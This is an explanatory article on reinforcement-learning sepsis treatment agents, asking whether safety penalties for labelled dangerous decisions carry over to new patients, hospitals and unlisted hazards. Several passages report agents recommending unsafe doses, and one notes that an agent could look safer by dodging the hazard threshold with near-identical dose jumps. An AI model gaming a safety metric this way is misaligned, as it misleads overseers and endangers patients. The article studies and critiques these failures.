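# Whether a clinical decision agent trained to avoid labelled unsafe actions stays safe with new patients and unlabelled hazards

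## How an agent is trained on labelled unsafe decisions, and what generalisation would mean

A clinical decision agent is a computer model that recommends a sequence of medical actions, such as a drug dose now, a blood test in an hour, and another dose once the result is back. Researchers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as possible over a course of treatment. Much of this work focuses on intensive care because monitors and laboratory tests there produce dense records. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, counted 21 such studies from the preceding decade, 16 of them on drug dosing.

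An agent that learns from reward alone can learn to choose treatments that a doctor would immediately reject. One remedy is to have clinicians list plainly dangerous decisions and to train the agent to avoid them. That leaves open whether the agent will also avoid those decisions in new patients, or avoid dangers that nobody listed.

### A sepsis patient, every four hours

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. In its worst form, septic shock, blood pressure falls so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Either can harm some patients, and experts disagree about the right amounts. Trials that compared restrictive with liberal fluid strategies after the first resuscitation found no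 difference in deaths (reviewed in Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*). Experts therefore cannot give an agent the correct dose for each patient. They can more easily agree on a few doses that are clearly wrong, which is why a list of dangerous decisions is attractive.

Suppose a doctor reviews the patient every four hours and sets the doses of fluid and vasopressor. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn this into a learning problem, using the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The state is the information the agent receives about the patient at one decision point, drawn from 47 measurements and characteristics.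 The action is one of 25 combinations: five levels of fluid, from none to the highest quarter of doses that doctors gave, crossed with five levels of vasopressor. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, similar to a treatment protocol with far more branches. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

An agent cannot safely learn by experimenting on patients, so it learns from recorded decisions and their outcomes, which is called offline reinforcement learning. In the usual method, the agent estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are reliable only for the states and actions that the records cover well enough to learn from, a region called the data support.

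Gottesman and colleagues' agent tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, while almost none had gone untreated. The algorithm therefore rated minimal treatment, with hardly any recorded deaths, above treatments with many. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a general fault in standard methods, which overestimate the value of actions that the records rarely or never show and may pick unsafe ones as a result. Newer methods lower those estimates, and some researchers confine the policy to treatments that the data support.

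The learned policy can also depend on choices that seem harmless. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. They trained on the same data five times, each time with a different random start for the clustering. The four later runs agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatments. Two agents trained on the same records and the same list of dangerous decisions could therefore make quite different mistakes outside that list.

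### Penalty, constraint and filter

A labelled unsafe decision is a pair of state $s$ and action $a$ that experts have marked as dangerous, such as giving no vasopressor when blood pressure is critically low despite ample fluid. The label $c(s,a)$ is 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others. Developers can use this label in three ways.

The simplest is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward in training. If $r(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward, the agent learns from

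$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The size matters a good deal. Take a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and an agent that estimates, rightly or wrongly, that a listed action raises the chance of survival from 60% to 70%. The expected reward goes from 20 to 40. A penalty of 10 leaves the dangerous action on top; a penalty of 30 does not. And if thin data have inflated the agent's estimate, the penalty must outweigh the inflation as well. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that this method needs careful tuning of the weights and guarantees nothing about how often violations occur.

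A constraint sets the permitted amount of harm directly. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with one account for reward and another for harm:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over patients treated under it, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the limit on expected harm. A policy that exceeds the limit is ruled out, however high its reward. Many algorithms solve this problem by penalising harm with a weight $\lambda$, which rises while expected harm exceeds $d$ and falls when it is below $d$.

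However, the limit applies to the average cost. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning under cost limits, gives a toy problem in which the best permitted policy takes the costly action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5. A rule that always blocked the costly action would miss this policy, which *ProSh* presents as a drawback of blocking. In a hospital, though, a policy that met its limit by giving half its patients a dangerous dose might be unacceptable. Nambiar and colleagues suggest a limit of zero for strict safety guidelines, which in theory would rule out such a policy.

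A filter sits between the agent and the patient and rejects listed actions when the agent is in use. For example, it can reject any recommended dose above a set maximum. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that requirements which must hold at every step are hard to learn, and that developers often enforce them with outside mechanisms like this. Nambiar and colleagues apply a filter to their agents' recommendations.

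A penalty affects the agent only during training. Afterwards, the trained policy, usually a neural network, treats a new patient according to similarities with patients in the training data, and nothing checks its decisions. This can help with decisions that aren't on the list of labelled unsafe ones. For example, a penalty for withholding vasopressors below some blood pressure may also change what the agent does just above it.

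A constraint fares little better, because its average belongs to the training population. Say a policy makes labelled errors in 1% of decisions for patients with working kidneys and in 10% for patients with kidney failure, and the limit is 2%. With 5% of decisions concerning kidney failure, the overall rate is 1.45% and the policy passes. In a hospital where they make up 30%, the same policy errs in 3.7% of decisions. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

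The filter protects new patients in the same way as the old ones if the patient's recorded state is correct. If the ceiling depends on a kidney test that the hospital has not yet run, or a cuff reads the blood pressure too high, the filter allows actions it should have blocked. It also doesn't protect against hazards that aren't on the list.

Another weakness of all these methods is that they take an action away without supplying a good replacement. An agent with too few options can overuse the ones it has. Gottesman and colleagues trained an agent whose only decision was whether to intubate (put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other way to help patients who needed treatment. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices, the overuse disappeared. They did not test taking options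 away from a trained agent, but that might cause a similar problem. An agent penalised for large fluid doses may turn to vasopressors, sometimes in patients for whom these are the worse choice and for whom the experts wrote no label.

### The same hazard, another hospital, an unlisted hazard

"Does the safety training generalise?" therefore runs together three questions that need different tests.

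To test whether the agent avoids the listed decisions in new patients from the same source, researchers evaluate it on held-out patients, whose records they keep out of training. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which uses the same kind of 25-action grid, is typical. It uses 4,043 MIMIC-III patients for training, 450 for tuning, and 500 for the final evaluation alone. Those 500 were treated in the same Boston wards as the other patients, by largely the same doctors.

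External validation tests whether the agent avoids the listed decisions in a hospital that supplied no training data, but it is rare. Nguyen and colleagues cite a systematic review of 21 studies of AI in intensive care, about three quarters of which had no external validation.

Researchers who count only the labelled unsafe decisions cannot tell whether the agent avoids dangerous decisions that the labels do not cover, even if they test it on both kinds of new patient. To detect those errors, they need either clinicians who review every recommendation or a second list of hazards that the developers withheld from training.

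The bookkeeping is simple. A dangerous decision is either on the list or off it, so the total unsafe rate of a policy is

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{labelled}} + U_{\text{unlabelled}}.$$

Safety training acts on the first term, and most evaluations measure only the first term. Consider an invented case of 1,000 decisions:

| | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe decisions | 20 | 5 |
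| Unlabelled unsafe decisions | 10 | 28 |
| All unsafe decisions | 30 | 33 |

A paper could truthfully report that the measured rate fell by 75%, from 2% to 0.5%, even though total errors rose from 30 to 33. Training removed 15 labelled errors, so an increase of more than 15 unlabelled errors makes the agent worse overall. Whether real agents behave like this is an empirical question. Unlabelled errors could equally fall too, if the agent has learned something about why the labelled decisions are dangerous.

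The sum counts all errors equally, even though some are more serious than others. If the 15 removed errors were mostly fatal and the 18 new ones mostly mild, the change would be an improvement. A careful study would weight each error by its expected harm, though the experts who set the weights would have more to disagree about.

### How patients and hospitals can differ from the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the patients, measurements or practices in the training data and those met in use. The best figures on such shifts come from a model that predicts deaths but makes no recommendations. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) followed this model across 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They scored it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the model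 gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A change in patient mix is the most familiar kind of shift. A community hospital may admit more frail people from nursing homes than a university hospital does, and a dose of fluid that a younger patient tolerates may overload an older patient's heart. In Toronto, models kept their performance when moved from academic to community hospitals, but not when moved from community to academic hospitals. For patients aged 65 and over, the move from community to academic hospitals lowered performance by 0.05 on the scale just described. Subasri and colleagues suspect that nursing-home admissions explain part of the difference.

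A measurement shift changes the recorded numbers but not the patients. A laboratory may replace a test, or a ward may buy blood-pressure monitors that read slightly higher, and then a state that meant "dangerously low" in training no longer does. The size of such effects is hard to predict. When two Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin blood test for heart damage, researchers detected no shift. At another hospital, only the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart strain, changed, and the model's score for patients with diseases of the nervous system dropped by 0.26.

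The BNP case is partly a matter of local practice, since how often a ward orders a test depends on the habits of its staff. Local practice varies a great deal in sepsis care. Nguyen and colleagues put average compliance with SEP-1, the United States government's checklist for early sepsis treatment, at about 49%, with wide variation between hospitals. In one network of emergency departments, practice varied markedly in fluids and in repeat measurements of lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues lack oxygen. An agent trained where every patient gets a second lactate test will encounter missing values elsewhere, and a missing value may mean that the patient looked well or that the night shift was busy.

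Hospital practice also affects a treatment agent in a way that it does not affect a predictor. The sepsis agent of Gottesman and colleagues controls fluids and vasopressors, while doctors control antibiotics. Anything the agent learned about waiting before giving more fluid came from a hospital with its own habit of giving antibiotics early or late. In a hospital that gives antibiotics later, the same action in the same recorded state can have a different result. A list of dangerous decisions drawn up for the first hospital may therefore be incomplete in the second.

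### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

A researcher can easily count labelled errors on held-out records by giving the agent each recorded state and looking up its recommended action in the list. However, the patient reached each recorded state under the doctors' treatment, not the agent's. If the agent had been in charge since admission, the patient would have been in a different condition by the second day, perhaps one that the records hardly contain.

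Unlabelled hazards have no list to look them up in. Short of expert review, they can only show up as worse outcomes, and nobody knows the outcomes of treatments that the patients did not receive. Researchers fill the gap with off-policy evaluation, which estimates from records of other people's decisions how well a new policy would do. The classic method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded patients so that they resemble patients whom the new policy had treated:

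$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

$R_n$ is the total reward for patient $n$, and the weight $w_n$ is the ratio of the probability of the recorded treatment sequence under the new policy to its probability under the doctors. If the new policy always recommends one action per state, a single mismatch sets the weight to zero. If doctors choose the agent's action half the time, then after 13 decisions, the average for a stay in the MIMIC-III sepsis data, only one patient in 8,192 still matches, and that patient has a weight of 8,192.

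The real figures are hardly kinder. Of 3,855 test patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average 25 had any weight under their learned policy. Those patients had stayed for 3.7 decision periods on average and so were not typical. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action kept only 167. In one comparison by a weighted version of the method, the policy that came out best was never to treat anyone. The only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had left without fluids or vasopressors, and doctors had done so because these patients were less ill. Any claim from such an estimate should come with the number of patients who carry it. (The AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis agent, rested its reported survival gain on weighted importance sampling.)

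A popular shortcut for evaluating agents is no more reliable. Several studies plotted mortality against the difference between the doctor's dose and the agent's, and treated the lowest mortality occurring where the two agreed as evidence in the agent's favour. Gottesman and colleagues got the same curve when they replaced the agent's recommendations with random treatment or no treatment.

Other estimators replace the missing outcomes with predictions, which makes the estimates less variable but adds the predicting model's errors. For example, the simulated value of the Boston sepsis policy was about 70 on a scale where 50 already meant that no patient died. Fitted Q evaluation, now a common choice, trains a separate model to predict the rewards of a fixed policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested it on agents that chose anti-clotting drugs, using data from 44,894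 stroke patients in a South Korean registry. Importance sampling was unusable there because the effective sample was only 0.21%. The agents' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times higher than those from fitted Q evaluation.

Fitted Q evaluation was also misleading. It first estimated the agent's advantage over doctors at 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early neurological deterioration, a marked worsening within 72 hours, the estimate rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the reward was based on disability after three months, which mostly reflects how severe the stroke was on arrival. Patient data from before treatment explained about 70% of the variation. Once Rhee subtracted the predictable part from both the disability score and the penalty, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also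 remove about a quarter of any true treatment effect, but the advantage fell by three quarters. The result comes from one author and one registry, and the penalty applied to a bad event, not to a listed decision. Still, adding a penalty that sounds like a safety measure raised the agent's estimated advantage without good evidence that the agent treated patients better.

The evaluation method can even change which policy appears to perform best. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Performance varied significantly with the metric and the formulation of the problem, and random treatment sometimes beat the trained agents. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis policies on simulated patients, recommends using simulation and importance sampling side by side, on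 the grounds that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. This is sensible, but a simulator and an estimator that draw on the same records share the same gaps. An unlabelled hazard is likely to fall in one of those gaps, because if doctors almost never made the dangerous choice, the records contain almost no patients who were harmed by it.

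## The AI Clinician retrained with penalties for four dangerous decisions

The AI Clinician is a sepsis agent that researchers at Imperial College London and their partners published in 2018. In 2022 some of them retrained it with penalties for four kinds of dangerous decision. They then counted how often the doctors, the original agent and the retrained agent made those decisions in the same records. The retrained agent made these decisions about 6% less often than the original agent.

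### The original agent and its critics

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues assigned each patient, at every four-hour step, to one of 750 clusters of patients with similar measurements. The agent's state consists only of that cluster. Its actions are the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor described earlier. Returns range from −100 to +100, depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The researchers used MIMIC-III to estimate how often patients moved from each cluster to every other one after each treatment. They then found the best action for each cluster by policy iteration, which scores a policy, improves it, and repeats until no change helps. The finished policy is in effect a table that lists one pair of doses for each cluster.

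The paper reported that the agent's choices had a higher estimated value than the doctors' choices, and that mortality in a separate validation cohort was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the agent's. The second finding is weak evidence for the agent, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same kind of mortality curve in an experiment with random treatment.

Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticized the first in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained their own version of the agent on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients and found that a policy of giving nobody any drugs usually scored higher than what the doctors did, much as Gottesman and colleagues had found.

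Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score comes only from the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias could not explain their own agent's score, because on average the agent recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. That answers one version of the objection, but the patients whose doctors happened to choose the agent's doses may still have done well for reasons the records don't show.

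The two groups also disagreed about blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues wanted an agent that reacts directly and quickly to low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defended a reward based on survival alone, because in several trials treatments that improved short-term measurements did not help patients live longer and sometimes shortened their lives. Three of them (Komorowski, Gordon and Faisal) later moved some way towards their critics' position when they worked on the 2022 study, which added immediate penalties for leaving very low blood pressure untreated.

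The 2019 reply is partly reassuring about how well the data supported the agent's recommendations. The developers had removed rare actions from the agent's choices, and doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters, but 5% of the time or less in the other 237, nearly a third. The reply also describes the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

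### Choosing the four decisions

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a safety engineering procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Under AMLAS, engineers identify how a system could cause harm, turn these hazards into testable requirements, and change the system until it meets them. According to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by two of the researchers, the safety specialist Yan Jia noticed that no fixed rule prevented the agent from choosing obviously dangerous doses.

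Clinicians on the team then picked situations in which a dose would be far too low or far too high. They relied on their own judgement and the medical literature because no simulator was good enough to explore the limits safely. They could also only pick scenarios that were recognisable from recorded measurements.

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries, and the usual target in sepsis is 65 mm Hg. Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough sign of how full the circulation is. Cumulative fluid balance is all the fluid a patient has received minus all the fluid lost.

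| Scenario | Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Decision points with this condition | Doctors made the dangerous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 times (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 times (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or lower and CVP 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 356 times (54%) |
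| D | MAP 75 or higher, CVP 15 or higher, and a fluid balance over 10 L | Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 times (37%) |

Surprisingly, doctors made an "obviously" dangerous decision more than half the time in scenarios A and C. Some of these decisions were probably mistakes, made under time pressure or with too few staff. Others may have been reasonable. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict which doctors' decisions would meet their definitions of dangerous, and found that the untreated patients in scenario A tended to have low lactate and little organ failure. Doctors may have accepted a low blood pressure reading in a patient who otherwise looked well. Some end-of-life patients whose low blood pressure went untreated also remained in the records.

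The high-pressure scenario also has exceptions. After certain brain haemorrhages, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. Festor and colleagues concede that CVP is a poor measure of fluid volume, although it was the closest measure in the data. The labels are therefore better read as "usually dangerous" than as "always dangerous", and an agent that occasionally took a labelled action could sometimes be right.

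No sharp line separates low from normal blood pressure, so the researchers repeated their comparison over a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician made fewer labelled errors than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats every decision as independent even though each patient contributes many decisions, often with similar blood pressure and the same doses.

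### What thirty points bought

To retrain the AI Clinician, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions of a dangerous decision. They found this penalty by trial and error and report that it was necessary and sufficient to change the policy.

If the new agent kept the old reward scale of −100 to +100, a single penalty of 30 cancels an apparent survival advantage of 15 percentage points (ignoring the discount on later rewards). In scenario A, the apparent advantage of no treatment in the records could easily be larger than that, because the untreated patients were less ill to begin with and more of them would have survived anyway. An agent that cannot fully account for this will attribute their better survival to the lack of treatment.

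The researchers trained the new agent with Q-learning, which updates its estimate of an action's value from one recorded step at a time. They then counted the labelled unsafe decisions across 984,269 decision points.

| | Labelled unsafe decisions | Share of all decisions | Reduction against doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | 1.9% | 11.9% |

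The paper's headline result is that the retrained agent made 12% fewer labelled errors than doctors, but the original agent had already achieved more than half of that reduction without penalties. The retrained agent made 1,150 fewer labelled errors than the original, a reduction of 5.7%. It improved in three scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth.

Even the 1,150 may not all be due to the penalties. The 2018 agent learned by policy iteration and the new one by Q-learning. If the comparison used the 2018 policy unchanged, the agents differed in algorithm as well as reward, and two algorithms trained on the same records can produce different decisions for many patients.

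The doctors' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the paper. A decision can belong to two scenarios, so the sum can exceed the total, but such a round difference might also be a mistake. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the two agents.

All these counts come from the training data, so they do not measure how often the retrained agent would make the listed decisions for held-out patients or at another hospital. The rate seems likely to be similar for held-out patients from Boston, because the agent chooses one of 25 actions for each of 750 clusters and, with about 1,300 decision points per cluster, can memorise little about individuals. The rate could differ at a hospital with different patients or monitors, where the same cluster could contain a different proportion of people with dangerously low blood pressure.

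### Estimated survival before and after

Festor and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to check whether the penalties had made treatment worse overall. They reported a median value of 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the retrained agent and 0 for the doctors, and concluded that safety had improved without substantially impairing performance.

The two agents' values are not directly comparable, as the researchers point out. The 99.5 was calculated with a reward that has no penalties, and the 90 with one that subtracts 30 points for every labelled unsafe decision. The drop of 9.5 points could consist entirely of penalties, with survival unchanged, or it could partly reflect additional deaths. Scoring the retrained policy with the old reward would separate the two effects. The difference from 99.5 would then be the estimated loss in survival, and calculating it would require no new data.

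All three numbers look strange as estimates of survival. On the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient lived, and 0 would mean that half died. But Komorowski and colleagues report that 22.5% of the patients in their data died, which would put the doctors at about 55. The 2022 study may have shifted or rescaled its values, but if it didn't, its comparison with doctors is very inaccurate.

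The original agent's interquartile range, 99.5 to 99.5, is also suspiciously narrow. An estimate based on only a few matching patients, nearly all of whom survived, would produce such a range. Gottesman and colleagues' estimates were similarly based on about 25 patients. These values probably cannot rule out that the penalties moderately reduced or increased the agent's benefit.

### Why most of the labelled errors survived

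The clusters may explain much of this. The labels depend on exact measurements, such as a MAP below 55, but the agent receives only the patient's cluster. Patients on both sides of the threshold can share a cluster, and the agent must choose the same doses for all of them.

Take an invented cluster of patients with fairly low blood pressure. Doctors left 100 of them untreated, and 10 of those had a MAP below 55. The 10 incur the penalty of 30 and the other 90 do not, so the average penalty for "no treatment" in this cluster is

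$$30 \times \frac{10}{100} = 3 \text{ points}.$$

That is worth only 1.5 percentage points of survival. If untreated patients in the cluster appear to do better than treated ones by more than this, the agent leaves everybody untreated and makes 10 labelled errors. A much larger penalty would make it treat everybody, including the 90 patients with higher blood pressure, who may not need the drugs.

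This explanation is an inference from the agent's design, not an experimental result, but it fits two of the findings. If clusters dilute the penalty, developers would need a large penalty to have any effect, and Festor and colleagues did need one. Dilution would also explain why scenario C showed no clear effect. Its condition occurred at only 661 decision points, an average of less than one for each of the 750 clusters, which is far too few for the agent to treat these patients as a separate group.

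But the other explanation, that the survival reward outweighs the penalty because untreated patients were healthier, also fits, and both may be true. A simple check of which clusters contain the remaining errors could help to separate them. If most are in clusters where few patients meet the dangerous condition, the cause is the agent's coarse view. If most are in clusters where nearly everyone meets it, the penalty is too small or the records are misleading.

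A filter of a few lines of code could have blocked all 18,929 remaining errors in these records, because all four conditions are thresholds on recorded measurements. It would also have blocked the occasional justified exception, and someone would have had to decide what dose to give instead. Still, a filter seems better than a penalty for hazards this easy to define, since the penalty left 94% of the agent's errors in place.

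### An earlier model that could see the hazard

A year earlier, a group led from the University of York had modified a different sepsis agent with much greater effect. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started with the whole process of giving vasopressors, from the screening of the patient to the nurse at the pump. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant asked at each step what would follow if something did not happen, happened needlessly, came late or was wrong. They arrived at six hazards:

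- no vasopressor
- an unnecessary vasopressor
- the wrong vasopressor
- a wrong dose
- a sudden change of dose
- a delay

The researchers focused on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Noradrenaline, the usual vasopressor in sepsis, leaves the blood within minutes, so an abrupt cut can make blood pressure collapse. An abrupt rise can cause a dangerous heart rhythm or a stroke. They counted a change of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in one step as hazardous, which in practice meant a jump between no drug and the highest of the five dose levels.

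Jia and colleagues' agent was a neural network that received the patient's measurements directly, without clustering. The original version had no information about how far a recommendation departed from the previous dose. They added this difference to the state and a penalty for large dose jumps to the training objective. They tested both versions on 2,160 MIMIC-III patients whose records were not used in training. The original agent made at least one hazardous jump in 35% of patients, the modified agent in 8%, and the doctors in 3%.

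A penalty reduced a labelled hazard by more than three quarters in held-out patients. This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's retraining provides, although the patients still came from the same hospital. It also lends some support to the idea that an agent can learn to avoid a dangerous decision only if its state includes what makes the decision dangerous. But this support is limited because the researchers changed the state and the penalty together, and because an agent that starts at 35% has many easy errors to eliminate. Even after the change, the agent made hazardous jumps in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did.

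The definition of the hazard misses some abrupt dose changes. Jia and colleagues represent each dose level by its median. The lowest level above zero is 0.04 and the highest is 0.786, so a jump between them is 0.746, just under the limit of 0.75. This jump is almost as abrupt as one from zero, but it incurs no penalty, and the published results group it with no change at all. An agent could therefore appear much safer by replacing jumps from zero with jumps from 0.04. It is unknown whether the modified agent did this, but the researchers could find out by moving the threshold.

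They also reported results for only one of the six hazards. An agent that has learned to avoid large dose changes may raise the dose too slowly when a patient suddenly deteriorates, and their list of hazards includes this kind of delay.

### Hazards outside the four scenarios

The retrained AI Clinician recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original did. Festor and colleagues suggest that this was a response to untreated low blood pressure, as in scenarios A and C. It would be an improvement if the extra doses went to patients with very low pressure.

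But the four scenarios cannot distinguish this from a worse change. A policy that gave every patient a low dose of vasopressor and a modest amount of fluid, whatever their condition, would make no labelled errors, because it would never leave a patient untreated or use a maximum dose. It would still be bad medicine, since many patients would get a powerful drug they don't need. The York team had listed an unnecessary vasopressor as a hazard, but only scenario B comes near it, and B covers only the highest dose. The retrained agent moved towards this policy. Because its clusters were coarse, it probably could not give more vasopressor to patients with very low blood pressure without also giving more to others in the same clusters.

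None of this shows that unlabelled errors increased. The researchers did not count them. They also did not assess the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions, because off-policy evaluation is difficult. A first check would be to count the new low-dose recommendations made for patients whose blood pressure was already adequate.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge other omissions, naming fluid given to patients with heart failure, swelling of the lungs or kidneys, or acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure in which fluid leaks into the air sacs. Extra fluid can worsen each of these conditions at doses well below the maximum in scenario D. They describe these hazards as more loosely defined than the four they used, and say that a fully developed system should consider them.

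They answer that developers can add scenarios step by step, since the method is a cycle of finding hazards, setting requirements and retraining. This is reasonable for hazards that somebody has noticed and can describe in terms of recorded data, because developers can label them and test for them. However, the agent can learn to withhold fluid in heart failure only if its state shows heart failure. If the states are clusters, these patients would also need to be grouped together. Each retraining can change other decisions, so developers would have to recheck all the earlier scenarios and look for new problems. The method also still depends on somebody thinking of each hazard, and it is unclear whether training on the first four gives any protection against a fifth.

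Festor and colleagues could have tested this by training an agent with penalties for scenarios A, B and C, counting its errors in D, and then repeating the process with each of the other scenarios left out. Fewer errors in the omitted scenario would have meant that the agent had learned something broader than the penalised scenarios, while more errors would have meant that the penalties had reduced some dangerous decisions but increased another.

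Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for hazards by altering measurements in MIMIC-III records and checking whether an agent's doses moved in the direction that treatment guidelines would suggest. One agent lowered its vasopressor dose as lactate rose, the wrong response for a patient who is getting worse. This kind of test requires a general idea of how treatment should respond to illness but no list of forbidden decisions, so it can find unlabelled errors, at least those that appear when one measurement changes.

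### The doctor as the last safeguard

Defenders of such agents can reply that the agents only advise doctors. Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a possible aid to doctors. The York team designed a process in which the doctor writes down a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, then makes the final decision. If the doctor reliably rejects dangerous advice, the remaining 1.9% error rate may not matter much.

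In *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) tested this in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor and patient charts. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians treated six patients and received advice that they believed came from an AI system. The advice was unsafe for two of the six patients. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

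Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. This is a substantial safeguard, but at the 83% rate, about 3,200 of the retrained AI Clinician's 18,929 labelled errors would still get through.

The real rate could well be lower. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate. One in three of their recommendations was unsafe, compared with about one in 50 from the retrained agent, and people who rarely see errors may become less alert to them. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients.

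The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At these rates, if an agent gave 1,000 recommendations and 19 were unsafe, doctors would stop about 16 unsafe recommendations and 285 safe ones. After a few weeks, they might approve recommendations without much thought or ignore the system.

In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried three times to change the physician's mind. This persuaded two of the 38, both junior doctors, to accept an unsafe recommendation they had been about to stop. Eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for half of the participants, showed that physicians looked longer at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe. They did not spend significantly more time on its explanations or go back to the patient's data. They apparently recognised a strange dose by its size, which would not help them notice an ordinary dose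 given to the wrong patient.

A more basic problem with scenario A is that doctors seem unlikely to overrule an agent that recommends what many of them would have done. In the MIMIC-III records, doctors gave little or no treatment at 54% of the decision points with a MAP below 55. A doctor is therefore less likely to catch an error that the agent learned from doctors than one that looks strange to them.

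Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied subtler errors in a randomised experiment with 228 critical-care physicians in the United States, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They used a real model trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer database than MIMIC-III. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar recorded cases and recommends the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths. On 6,928 held-out patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. But the advantage disappeared, and may have reversed, in patients who had abnormal results in many organ systems or whose plausible treatments differed widely.

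The researchers chose six complex cases of this sort, partly by searching for patients who, for example, had borderline blood pressure and a history of heart failure and had recently received a lot of fluid. Such patients resemble those whom the four AI Clinician scenarios leave out. Five experts rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose a top-rated one.

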